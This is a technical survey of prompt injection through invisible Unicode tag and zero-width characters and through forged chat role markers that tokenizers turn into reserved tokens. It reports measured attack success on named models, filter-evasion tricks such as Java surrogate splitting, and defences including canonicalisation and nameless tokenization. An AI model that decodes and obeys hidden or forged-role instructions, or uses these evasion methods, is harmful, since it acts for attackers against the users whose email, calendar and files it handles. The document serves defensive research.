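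*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) examined one of these encodings, which shifts ordinary letters onto medieval musical symbols. Claude decoded it almost perfectly but failed when the shift was one or two places larger. In o200k, a public tokenizer, 29 of the 30 symbols in one stretch each become the same two tokens followed by a third for the last byte, which again equals the letter's ASCII code plus 64. This pattern may explain why Claude can decode the symbols, but Claude's tokenizer is secret, and GPT-4o kept some of its ability with a shift one place larger. Erziev calls the tokenizer explanation "pure speculation". Neither experiment tested what happens inside a model when it reads a tag letter.

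Erziev also found that a model can decode a harmful request without complying with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to only 9 of 100 harmful requests, although Erziev tried each one in up to 50 encodings that the model had already shown it could read.

### Eight characters for one letter

Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the line, are another way to hide text. Ordinarily, the zero-width space, U+200B, marks where a line may break, and the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps neighbouring letters from joining in scripts such as Arabic. Neither corresponds to a letter, so a hidden message needs a code. A common code uses U+200B for 0 and U+200C for 1 to write the eight bits of each ASCII character.

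With one invisible character per bit, the letter A (01000001 in binary) becomes eight characters. "Meet at noon" takes 96 of them, or 288 bytes in UTF-8, compared with twelve tag characters and 48 bytes. To decode this text, a model has to track a long run of two nearly identical characters, divide it into eights and convert each group, rather than change one byte per letter.

Any two invisible characters can encode hidden text in binary. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* uses the invisible multiplication and plus signs from mathematical notation. Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, just enough for each to represent one value of a byte. They normally choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a plain and a coloured emoji, but *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they change nothing visible after an ordinary letter.

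A filter that removes only the tag block misses many other invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and format characters it tested had no visible effect in any of three settings: a terminal, a document and a spreadsheet file.

### Hints and tools in *Reverse CAPTCHA*

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) compared tag characters with zero-width binary on five models. The test used 30 visible trivia questions, each paired with a hidden instruction to reply with a specific wrong word. An answer counted as following the hidden instruction only if it contained the wrong word and not the correct one.

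Graves varied how much help the model had. At the lowest level, nothing mentioned hidden text. At the next, the developer's instructions named the invisible code points and stated that they encoded an instruction. The third level added complete decoding rules. The fourth kept the rules but worded the hidden text like an attack, ordering the model to ignore all previous instructions. Two encodings at four levels, plus a control with no hidden text, gave 270 cases. Each model answered every case several times, with and without a tool for running Python, for a total of 8,308 answers.

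| Model | Without tool | With tool | Zero-width, both settings | Tags, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

These averages include the cases with hints, which made up three quarters of the encoded cases. Without hints or a tool, no model complied in more than 1.1 per cent of cases. With the tool but no hints, compliance ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. Compliance was high only when models had both the tool and a hint. Claude Opus 4 then followed every tag message, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the zero-width messages.

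The tool helps because a short program can do the conversion exactly. The compliant answers typically contained such a program, which subtracted E0000 from each code point or regrouped the bits. A developer who lets an assistant run code for an unrelated reason may therefore also give it a decoder.

GPT-5.2 complied with almost no tag messages even when it had a tool and full rules. Graves suspects this is due to a difference between tokenizers. OpenAI's service may instead have removed the characters before they reached the model, or the model may have decoded the instructions and declined to follow them.

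The effect of the attack wording is also hard to interpret. Compliance fell from 32.0 per cent with harmless wording to 23.9 per cent with attack wording for Claude Opus 4, and from 11.8 to 6.1 per cent for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7 to 59.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The attack cases always came with full decoding rules, whereas the averages for harmless wording appear to include cases without hints, so Sonnet's rise may come from the better hints. The other two models complied less despite those hints, which is better evidence that they resist attack wording.

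An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't add hints to the developer's instructions, so Graves' results without hints are the relevant ones, and they are low. The results with hints measure what the models could do if something else in the prompt explained the code.

### Hidden instructions in a school assignment

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) tested much the same weakness for a benign purpose and found far higher rates without any hints. It presents a tool for teachers who want to know whether a student has pasted an assignment into a chatbot and handed in the reply. The tool uses tag characters to add an instruction to the assignment, asking the model to begin its reply with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed code that the teacher can search for.

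The researchers gave each model four assignments, three times each. Grok 4 Fast, the large Qwen3 model and several generations of Gemini and Claude received the top rating, meaning the code appeared in every trial. The ratings combine the researchers' trials with earlier reports by others, so they are weaker evidence than the trial count suggests. In a second test of newer models on 5 August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each produced the code in all six control trials.

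One likely reason for the gap is that Graves' hidden instruction told the model to give a wrong answer, while the teacher's only added two lines to an otherwise normal answer. But a conflict with the visible text didn't always stop the models from complying. When Aiersilan and colleagues added a visible instruction not to include a reminder or closing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden text in all six trials, Grok 4.5 in five, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, in none.

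Visible instructions worked better when they were about the source of the text. If the student told the model to treat the pasted assignment as data, or to ignore instructions inside it, each model produced the code in at most one trial per wording. That is a large reduction, but the model must follow the instruction and the user must already suspect something.

Some models never produced the code. Aiersilan and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's tokenizer loses the tag characters. This seems inconsistent with *UTF-8 Plumbing*, which classifies the tokenizer as byte-level, because a byte-level tokenizer can represent any character. The model may have received the bytes but been unable to use them.

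The hidden text survived most of the channels a teacher might use to distribute it. Gmail, Outlook, Word, Google Docs, PDF export and Slack all preserved it exactly. Posts on X (formerly Twitter) and some versions of Apple Notes lost it. An attacker could also send hidden instructions through any channel that preserves the teacher's.

### What vendors have done

Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested the main chatbots in 2025. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed the hidden text, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*.

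Gemini's case drew the most attention because the assistant can read a user's Google calendar and email. FireTail's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* demonstrates an attack that uses a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Hidden text in the title adds that the meeting is optional, and Gemini repeats this when it describes the event to the user. Markopoulos could also make Gemini report a false organiser and a false meeting link. The user didn't have to accept the invitation first.

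FireTail reported this to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that, according to FireTail, Google believed the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person.

Google's position is reasonable for the demonstration, in which Gemini gave its user false information but didn't open anyone else's data or change a record. In the terms Microsoft uses for Windows, Google hasn't committed to defending a boundary here. But the target of a social engineering attack can usually inspect the message, whereas here the calendar displays one title and the assistant reports another. Google's answer also does little to reassure a developer whose assistant can send messages or delete files, since text hidden the same way could contain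 instructions to do either.

AWS treats removing tag characters as the application developer's job. Its guide provides code for doing this before text reaches a model. It also suggests that customers of its Bedrock service use a rule that blocks prompts and answers containing tag characters. The rule can't remove the characters and let the rest of the text through, and AWS advises customers to test it on their normal traffic for false alarms.

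The latest published tests of the chatbots themselves are from the summer of 2026:

| Product | FireTail, 2025 | Aiersilan and colleagues, to 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Appeared to remove tags | GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to them; removal inferred |
| Claude | Appeared to remove tags | Claude Opus 5 read the text and warned the user |
| Gemini | Followed hidden text | 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash followed it in every control trial |
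| Grok | Followed hidden text | Grok 4.5 followed it in every control trial |
| DeepSeek | Followed hidden text | V3 and V3.1 followed it in a minority of trials |
| Copilot | Appeared to remove tags | Not tested |

Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden characters, summarised the hidden request and said it hadn't acted on it. The tag characters must therefore have reached the model. Either Anthropic no longer removes them, or Claude already received them in 2025 but didn't respond to them, and FireTail could have mistaken the lack of response for removal. A warning is more useful to the user than silent removal, but it depends on the model responding correctly each time. Vendors can change how their products handle these characters without notice, so developers have to repeat the test on the product and version they use.

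### Phishing emails with split words

In February 2026 Microsoft found tag characters in millions of emails, but none of the messages its researchers examined contained instructions for a model. The first version of its rule for detecting hidden prompts in customers' mail flagged any character in the tag block, so it kept reporting harmless messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from mail-security systems and from researchers testing or forwarding such text.

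On 8 February the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. Most advertised business loans and credit, and came from about 150 sender domains with names that combined words such as "capital", "funding" and "boost". The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. In the first phase, volume was between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday and close to zero at weekends. By late March it had fallen by about 80 per cent. It dropped sharply again after 15 May, though a small number of messages continued until Microsoft's count ended in mid-June.

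The senders had put a single tag space inside words that a spam filter might look for:

`fun` [tag space] `ding`

The recipient reads "funding" because the tag space doesn't display. A filter that searches for that exact word misses it because of the extra character in the middle. A statistical filter can also fail, since its tokenizer may produce "fun", some rare tokens and "ding" instead of the familiar word. Ptacek and Newsham's network monitor had the same problem in 1998, when it assembled "noXon" from a packet that the destination had rejected.

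In the calendar demonstration of prompt injection, the person misses text that the model reads, whereas in these emails the person reads the message as its sender intended and the filter may misread it. Both are parser differentials that depend on the same characters, but finding one is not evidence of the other. Microsoft wrote its rule to find attacks on AI assistants, but the jump in February was not a wave of such attacks.

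The trick seems to have gained the senders little against Microsoft's product. Layers that didn't depend on the tag characters, such as checks on links and the sender's reputation, flagged over 99 per cent of the messages. The product can also extract the visible words from a picture of a message, which restores "funding". ActiveCampaign stated that its checks give the same result with or without invisible characters. Both companies are describing their own systems, and the figures don't show how many messages got past other providers' filters. Fortra, a security company, had documented the same campaign before the senders adopted tag characters, and the campaign continued after they stopped using them.

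### Removing invisible characters

Microsoft advises normalising text before matching it against anything. The general term is canonicalisation, which means converting input to one standard form before checking it. For text containing tag characters, the simplest standard form is the same text with those characters removed.

An application has to remove invisible characters after any decoding. A web page can write tag A as `&#xE0041;`, which contains only visible ASCII characters. If the application removes tag characters before converting this notation, the filter finds nothing and the conversion then creates an invisible letter. JSON escapes and Base64 text cause the same problem. The application also has to remove invisible characters before keyword searches, classifiers and the tokenizer run, and it has to give the model the cleaned text. A filter that cleans only its own copy may approve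 "Meeting" and pass the hidden half of the title to the assistant. A guard model may also miss zero-width text that the main model can decode.

Even when a filter runs at the right point, it can fail if it removes tag characters in a single pass. AWS describes a case in the programming language Java, which stores text in 16-bit units. A tag character is too large for one unit, so Java splits it into two halves, called surrogates. An attacker can put a complete tag character between the two halves of another. When the filter removes the complete one, the halves join to form a new tag character. Similarly, deleting "noon" once from `nonoonon` leaves "noon". The AWS code therefore repeats the removal until the text stops changing. It also deletes stray halves, since many models can put them back together. In Python, which stores whole code points, one pass is enough.

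An application that discards the original text loses the evidence of an attempted attack. FireTail therefore runs its detection on the raw input. Microsoft recommends treating tag characters in email as a strong warning sign because they are rare in normal messages. Embrace The Red recommends filtering a model's answers as well as its prompts.

Removing tag characters does little damage to legitimate text. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales reach the model as plain black flags, which AWS considers acceptable for most businesses. An application that needs these flags can keep their three exact sequences and remove every other tag character. Keeping all tag characters that follow a black flag would be a mistake, because an attacker can put a black flag before hidden text.

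Counting characters is less reliable. A detection rule published by Cisco triggers when it finds more than ten matches. A message with two England flag emoji would trigger it, because each flag contains six tag characters, but the word "meet" written in tag characters would not.

Zero-width characters are harder to remove because people need them. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, several Indian scripts use the zero-width joiner, and many emoji are simpler emoji linked by joiners. Variation selectors also occur in ordinary emoji, and Arabic and Hebrew text may contain invisible marks that control its direction. Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that an encoding produces instead of deleting whole categories of characters. Ordinary writing doesn't require 96 zero-width spaces and non-joiners in a row, so a filter can remove such a run without damaging a Persian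 word that contains a single non-joiner.

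## Role markers that become reserved tokens

Unlike tag characters, the markers that separate messages in a prompt are visible text, so anyone who reads a web page or an email can see a forged one. But the reader can't tell from the text, or from a log of it, whether the tokenizer turns the marker into one reserved token, which is kept for marking structure, or into several ordinary tokens.

### From messages to one sequence

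A developer gives a chat model a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are system (for the developer's directions), user and assistant. Many models also have a tool role, for the output of programs that the model can call. A chat template turns the list into one text, with markers at the boundaries between messages. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running open models, stresses that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Formats vary, and the guide shows two models that were trained from the same base model but use different markers.

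The markers also affect what the model writes next. A template usually ends the prompt with the marker that opens an assistant message, so the model writes a reply. Hugging Face warns that without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead.

Many tokenizers hold a table of marker strings, each with a reserved number, and search the text for these strings before splitting the rest into ordinary tokens. Suppose a model's marker for a new message were `%%TURN%%`. It could reach the model in two ways (the marker and the numbers are invented):

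| Encoding | Pieces | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | `%%TURN%%` | 50001 |
| Ordinary | `%%` `TURN` `%%` | 88, 4127, 88 |

Both rows decode to the same eight characters. The real marker that opens a message in Qwen3, a family of open models, has twelve characters, and the tokenizer turns it into either one token or six.

Problems arise when software builds the whole prompt as text and then tokenizes it. If a tool returns a web page that contains `%%TURN%%`, the tokenizer gives that marker the same number as the markers from the template. The application received the page in a separate field, so it has the page's boundaries, but the tokenizer gets only the combined text. This is a parser differential between two conventional programs, and the model receives the tokenizer's version.

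Mistral changed its design partly for this reason. Its first tokenizer encoded role markers as ordinary text, which users could type in their messages. In later versions, described in Mistral's *Control Tokens*, the software encodes each message separately and then inserts the marker numbers around it. Users can't type these markers because they "do not exist in the string spectrum". This protection applies to Mistral's own library, which converts requests directly to numbers. As Mistral notes, Hugging Face's Transformers library converts the request to a string first, which can let typed markers become reserved tokens.

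### The fixed-bytes experiment

Researchers already knew that forged markers make prompt injection more effective, but a forged marker has both recognisable text and a reserved token number. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) separates the effects of the two by changing the token numbers while keeping every byte of the prompt fixed.

In their threat model, the attacker controls only the text of one tool result, not the system message, the user's task, the list of tools or the server settings. The attack succeeds if the agent, a model that calls tools, calls one that the attacker named. The defender runs an open-weight model, whose trained weights are published, on their own server and so decides how to tokenize the tool result. The researchers confirmed that in vLLM, a common program for serving such models, markers inside user messages and tool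 results became reserved tokens. The study does not cover hosted services that accept only text.

The main test cases come from InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs a user's task with a simulated tool response containing an injected instruction. The researchers took 400 cases in which the instruction calls a harmful tool and 400 in which it steals data. They prepared each case in several versions:

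| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved tokens | Normal tokens |
| Split | Ordinary tokens | Normal tokens |
| Matched | Reserved tokens | Some words cut into extra pieces |
| Plaintext | None; role names in plain words | Normal tokens |

The first three versions contain identical text. Comparing Reserved with Split seems enough to show what the reserved tokens contribute, but splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer. An unusual token sequence can alter a model's behaviour by itself, so a fall in attack success might come from the extra tokens. The Matched condition removes this explanation. It keeps the reserved tokens and cuts ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces, until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as under Split. The researchers call the remaining difference the identity gap:

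Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

For GLM-4.5 on harmful tool calls, the gap in attack success rate (ASR) is 71.1 − 11.1 = 60.0 percentage points. If anything, the comparison probably understates the effect, because Matched cuts words in ways the tokenizer never does, while Split uses the tokenizer's normal encoding of the marker text.

### Attack success with and without reserved tokens

Removing the reserved tokens cut attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families:

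| Model | Attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful call | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful call | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful call | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
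| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful call | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

The Reserved and Matched columns are nearly equal, so the extra tokens barely reduce the attacker's success. Placing them right next to the marker gave similar results, although on Llama-3.1 extra tokens just after the marker explained part of the gap, which stayed above 40 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, an attacker whose markers arrive as ordinary tokens does worse than one who uses no markers.

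Qwen3-8B is the exception. It follows the forged text nearly as often without the reserved tokens as with them, and far more often than it follows the plain version. The marker's spelling seems to affect this model, since capitalising the first letter lowered the attack's success rate by another 39 points. The 8-point gap on harmful calls is real but varies with the sample and the forged text. It held when Zhan and colleagues ran every case in the benchmark, but on two of three samples of 400 it wasn't significant in every run. With two other forged texts, the gap was about zero and 19 points. The same two texts gave gaps of 55 and 62 points on Llama-3.1.

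Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, the gap on harmful calls grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Success fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent under Split but rose slightly in the conditions with reserved tokens. In most of the new failures, the model made no tool call. Apparently, it had been using its reasoning to work out from the text that a new message had begun, which was unnecessary with a reserved token. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, and its gap grew from about 18 to 35 points.

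The effect also appears in longer tasks. In AgentDojo, another benchmark, agents work through many steps, and an attack counts only if the tools carry out the attacker's goal. On 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. In a separate set of banking tasks, Split reduced attacks on Llama-3.1 from 22.5 to 6.7 per cent, and the agent still completed about as many of its users' tasks. For Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-32B, the gap is smaller than for harmful calls on InjecAgent, where far more attacks succeed in the first place.

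### One vector at the marker's position

A model works with the vectors it looks up for its tokens, so the next experiment changed only those. Zhan and colleagues kept the whole sequence of tokens in place and, wherever a reserved marker stood, gave the model a different vector. They ran all 510 harmful-call cases:

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
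| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Average over the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| No swap, marker split as usual | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama-3.1, the attack stayed almost as strong when the marker's vector was replaced with that of an unrelated reserved token, which marks calls to built-in tools. The vector of the nearest ordinary token worked just as well, but the average of the vectors for the pieces that spell the marker did not. The attack's strength therefore depends on the kind of vector in that position, not the token number. The Qwen3-8B results for the other reserved token are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because the attack succeeds in more than three quarters of cases whichever vector is used.

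The researchers also searched for ordinary spellings that come close to the reserved vector on average. Qwen3's marker for opening a message can be split into ordinary tokens in 90 ways. Using the closest spelling instead of the farthest gained the attacker at most 17 points on the three models tested, and nothing on Llama-3.1. Restoring the reserved token gained the attacker 18 to 47 points more than using the closest spelling.

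This sensitivity seems to come from instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Base models don't stop at the end of a message, so counting their tool calls would be meaningless. The researchers instead compared logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. A positive figure means that reserved markers favoured the attacker's tool more than split ones did:

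| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

The figure rose in all three pairs. Zhan and colleagues suggest that during this training a reserved marker occurs only where a message really begins or ends, so its vector becomes a signal that new instructions may follow. A forged marker with the same vector would act as the same signal. These increases fit this account, though nobody has observed the signal developing during training.

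### An earlier null result

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had found almost no effect in a similar experiment, reported in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. When they split role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the target tool call fell from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Removing the markers' brackets instead lowered it to 0.05 per cent. They concluded that the model responds to text shaped like a tag and doesn't need specific reserved tokens.

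When Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character split to their own cases, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell by 54 points. They attribute the contradiction with Deng's team's result to what each study measured. Deng's team reported a probability, using only cases where the attack already worked and a plain injection failed. Zhan's team selected their own cases in the same way and measured the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, this probability started above 99 per cent in every case and fell by only 0.14 points on average, so attacks that fail when the model has to write a whole response did not show up in the measurement. On Llama-3.1, the probability fell from 95.5 to 55.7 per cent.

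The explanation is convincing, but Zhan's team did not rerun the original experiment. They used their own forged text and measured the probability of the tool's name after supplying the opening of a tool call, whereas Deng and colleagues describe the probability of generating the call itself. The earlier conclusion is still fairly accurate for Qwen3-8B, the one model it came from. With the tokenizer's normal split, the marker's text accounts for most of the attack's effect on that model. It would be a mistake to extend that finding to other models.

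### What the standard option leaves out

A developer can produce the Split condition by turning on `split_special_tokens`, an option listed on Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* reference page that is off by default. The tokenizer then splits special tokens into ordinary pieces. For example, the beginning-of-text marker `<s>` becomes `<`, `s` and `>`.

The option applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares special. A publisher can add a token without declaring it special, and this is the default in the library's function for adding tokens. Such a token still has its own number, and the tokenizer still matches its text as a single unit. According to the reference page, declaring a token special "mostly changes the normalization behavior", so publishers had little reason to treat the choice as a security decision.

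Many publishers declare the role markers special but not the tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool call or a tool's output begins and ends. A tokenizer option that covers only special tokens then protects the boundaries between user and system messages but not the tool boundaries, although much untrusted text enters an agent's prompt through tool results. The tokenizer gives no error or warning.

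Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct configurations because many share a tokenizer. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, the option failed to split at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could place in a prompt. The count includes the markers around a model's reasoning. Qwen3 had six such tokens and DeepSeek-V3.1 had thirteen, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had none.

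These tokens also strengthen an attack. When a forged text contained only tool-protocol tokens, using their reserved form added 9 to 20 points on the four models tested. This attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than a forged system message, so the option does remove the stronger version, but it doesn't do what a developer would assume from its name.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026), an independent audit from the same month, tested 256 chat tokenizers by placing marker text in a user message. By default, all 256 turned the text into a reserved token. With the option on, 56.6 per cent still did, including 84.7 per cent of the Qwen tokenizers and none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. The two teams chose models and counted tokens differently, so their percentages shouldn't match exactly, but both found the gap in more than half of the models.

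### Tokens without a name

A more thorough repair is to stop using one tokenizer for two jobs. The template has to be able to produce reserved tokens, and the contents of a message should never produce them. Yang and colleagues state the second requirement as a condition:

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*

The condition requires that no text an attacker writes can make *E*, the program that encodes message content, produce a number in *C*, the set of reserved numbers that the template uses. To meet it, the researchers copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table that links marker strings to reserved numbers. The copy splits ordinary text as before, but now treats markers as ordinary text too. The reserved tokens still exist and the model still has vectors for them, but the copy cannot produce them from any typed text.

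The template needs a separate step. The software fills it in with placeholders where the messages belong, finds the markers that came from the template, and replaces them with their numbers. It then swaps in the real messages and sends all the remaining text through the copied tokenizer. Mistral's library follows the same principle, but this method works from the finished output of any template, so a developer doesn't have to write new code for each model.

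The guarantee depends on the emptied table being the only possible source of reserved numbers. Zhan's team, who built a similar encoder for untrusted text, found an exception in Kimi-K2, which keeps five tool-protocol tokens in its basic vocabulary. For such models they wrote a variant that rules out those five numbers. They also warn against bypassing the table by calling the tokenizer's inner splitting routine. This appears to work on plain English markers, but it drops leading spaces and some accents, and returns nothing for emoji.

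Yang's team tried 16,415 versions of real markers, altered in ways such as changed capitalization, added spaces and full-width letters. Standard tokenization produced a reserved token from 27.3 per cent of them, the usual option from 5.1 per cent, and nameless tokenization from none.

The cost on normal text is negligible. Every attack-free prompt in the study produced the same tokens as before, and average accuracy on three standard language tasks was 88.9 per cent, against 89.1 with standard tokenization. The researchers attribute the difference to random variation in one model. Filters that delete, mask or respell markers also left accuracy on these tasks unchanged, but they damage text that is about markers, such as a server log or programming documentation. Yang's team tested this with 200 questions that asked a model to copy, identify, count or redact the markers in a passage:

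| Treatment of message content | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard tokenization | 8.5% |
| Delete markers | 2.2% |
| Replace markers with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Respell markers with look-alike letters | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9% |

The questions are artificial, and they don't show how often a real application handles such text.

### Attacks that remain

Nameless tokenization guarantees which tokens the model receives, and the model may still follow the text. Yang and colleagues tested five models, with an injected instruction to print a harmless code. The system message at first described only the task:

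| Attack | Standard | Nameless |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |

The repair barely weakened the forged user message, and with a differently worded instruction it made no difference on average. Deleting the markers worked better here, reducing success to 74.6 per cent, but it altered the content. The large fall for forged tool results comes almost entirely from one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Forged system messages became more successful. The researchers think this is because the forged text now sits inside the user's message instead of in its own message, which makes some models more likely to comply. On Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 25.7 to 90.9 per cent.

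These figures seem to contradict Zhan's results. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, but the reserved tokens added 58 points in Zhan's study and only 0.3 in Yang's when the team forged a user message. The likely reason is again that the success rate in Yang's study was already close to its maximum without them. In Yang's first test, the plain instruction succeeded in 63 per cent of cases on this model, and markers in ordinary text raised that to nearly 100.

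In a second test, Yang's team added to the system message that the user's text was data and that the model should ignore any instructions inside it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain instruction then succeeded in only 4.1 per cent of cases, but a forged user message still worked in 98.3 per cent. Nameless tokenization reduced the latter figure to 50.0 per cent. It reduced the success rate of the same attack on Ministral-3-8B from 99.0 to 23.3 per cent, and that of forged tool results on Qwen-3.8-27B from 53.4 to 0.7 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B followed nearly every injected instruction with or without nameless tokenization. The method therefore helps most when the model already tends to treat outside text as data and the reserved token overrides that tendency.

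Training can provide further protection. Yang's team also tested a published model trained with ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the model. With either tokenizer, each of the four attacks they ran succeeded in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, but the model's accuracy on normal tasks was 74.7 per cent, compared with 86.1 for a version without that training. With a milder training method, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0 to 2.0 per cent but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6 to 63.2, so a developer should test the combination before relying on it.

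An attacker can also adapt by replacing the reserved tokens with other text. Zhan and colleagues searched for replacements that contain no reserved token and found some that came within 2 to 12 points of the undefended attack on all four models. On three of the models, the best replacements were ordinary tokens whose vectors lie near those of the reserved markers.

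## Role markers that stay ordinary text

Splitting a forged marker into ordinary tokens removes a false signal from the prompt, but the model still has to determine who sent each piece of text. A simple, exact method is to find the last reserved token that opened a message and read the role name after it. If the tokenizer has split any forged markers, nothing inside a tool result can change the role this method identifies. But nothing in a model's design makes it use this method. It may instead infer the speaker from wording and layout, which an attacker can imitate with ordinary characters.

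The speaker matters because developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes models that treat text as coming from the role it resembles, whatever its markers indicate. Role spoofing attacks exploit this confusion to impersonate the user. A model that mistakes text on a web page for its user's message will follow the hierarchy by obeying that text.

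### The same request from two senders

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this impersonation works on commercial models. A model may decline a harmful request whoever makes it, so attack success rate alone can't show whether the impersonation worked. The experiment included a control in which the real user had one task done and then asked for the attacker's task. In the attack, the user asked only for the first task, but the tool result contained text imitating a continuing conversation in which the user seemed to ask for the attacker's task too. Any forged markers in this text reached the model as ordinary tokens.

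They drew more than 100 random pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's workspace tasks:

| Model | Ratio | Real user asks | Injected text asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 22.0% |

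A ratio of 100 per cent means that the model carried out injected requests as often as the user's own. Claude Opus 5's ratio is above 100 only by a margin that chance can explain. It carried out 29.7 per cent of the injected requests, and it declined most of these tasks whether they came from the injected text or from the user. Without the control, the 29.7 per cent would look like fairly good resistance.

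Some of AgentDojo's attacker tasks are plainly malicious, such as forwarding a security code and then deleting the email containing it. Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test that draws both the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool of 24. A typical task is to read an email and add the meeting it mentions to a calendar. Without an attack, every model made the right tool call more than 95 per cent of the time. Under attack, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task in 100 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.8 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5 per cent, but its AgentDojo ratio shows that it doesn't resist reliably.

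### When tools escape their output

These figures assume that the tool escapes nothing, so the attacker's line breaks, quotation marks and brackets all reach the prompt unchanged. The figures aren't comparable with AgentDojo's usual results because the benchmark normally writes tool results in YAML, a structured text format that escapes some characters.

Edelman and colleagues repeated the test on two models with escaping in place. In YAML, injected requests succeeded 86.6 per cent as often as the user's own on GPT-5.4, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. In JSON, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratio was 82.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5. JSON's escapes stop a parser from mistaking where a value ends, but a model can still read the value as a conversation because it can recognise an escaped line break as a line break.

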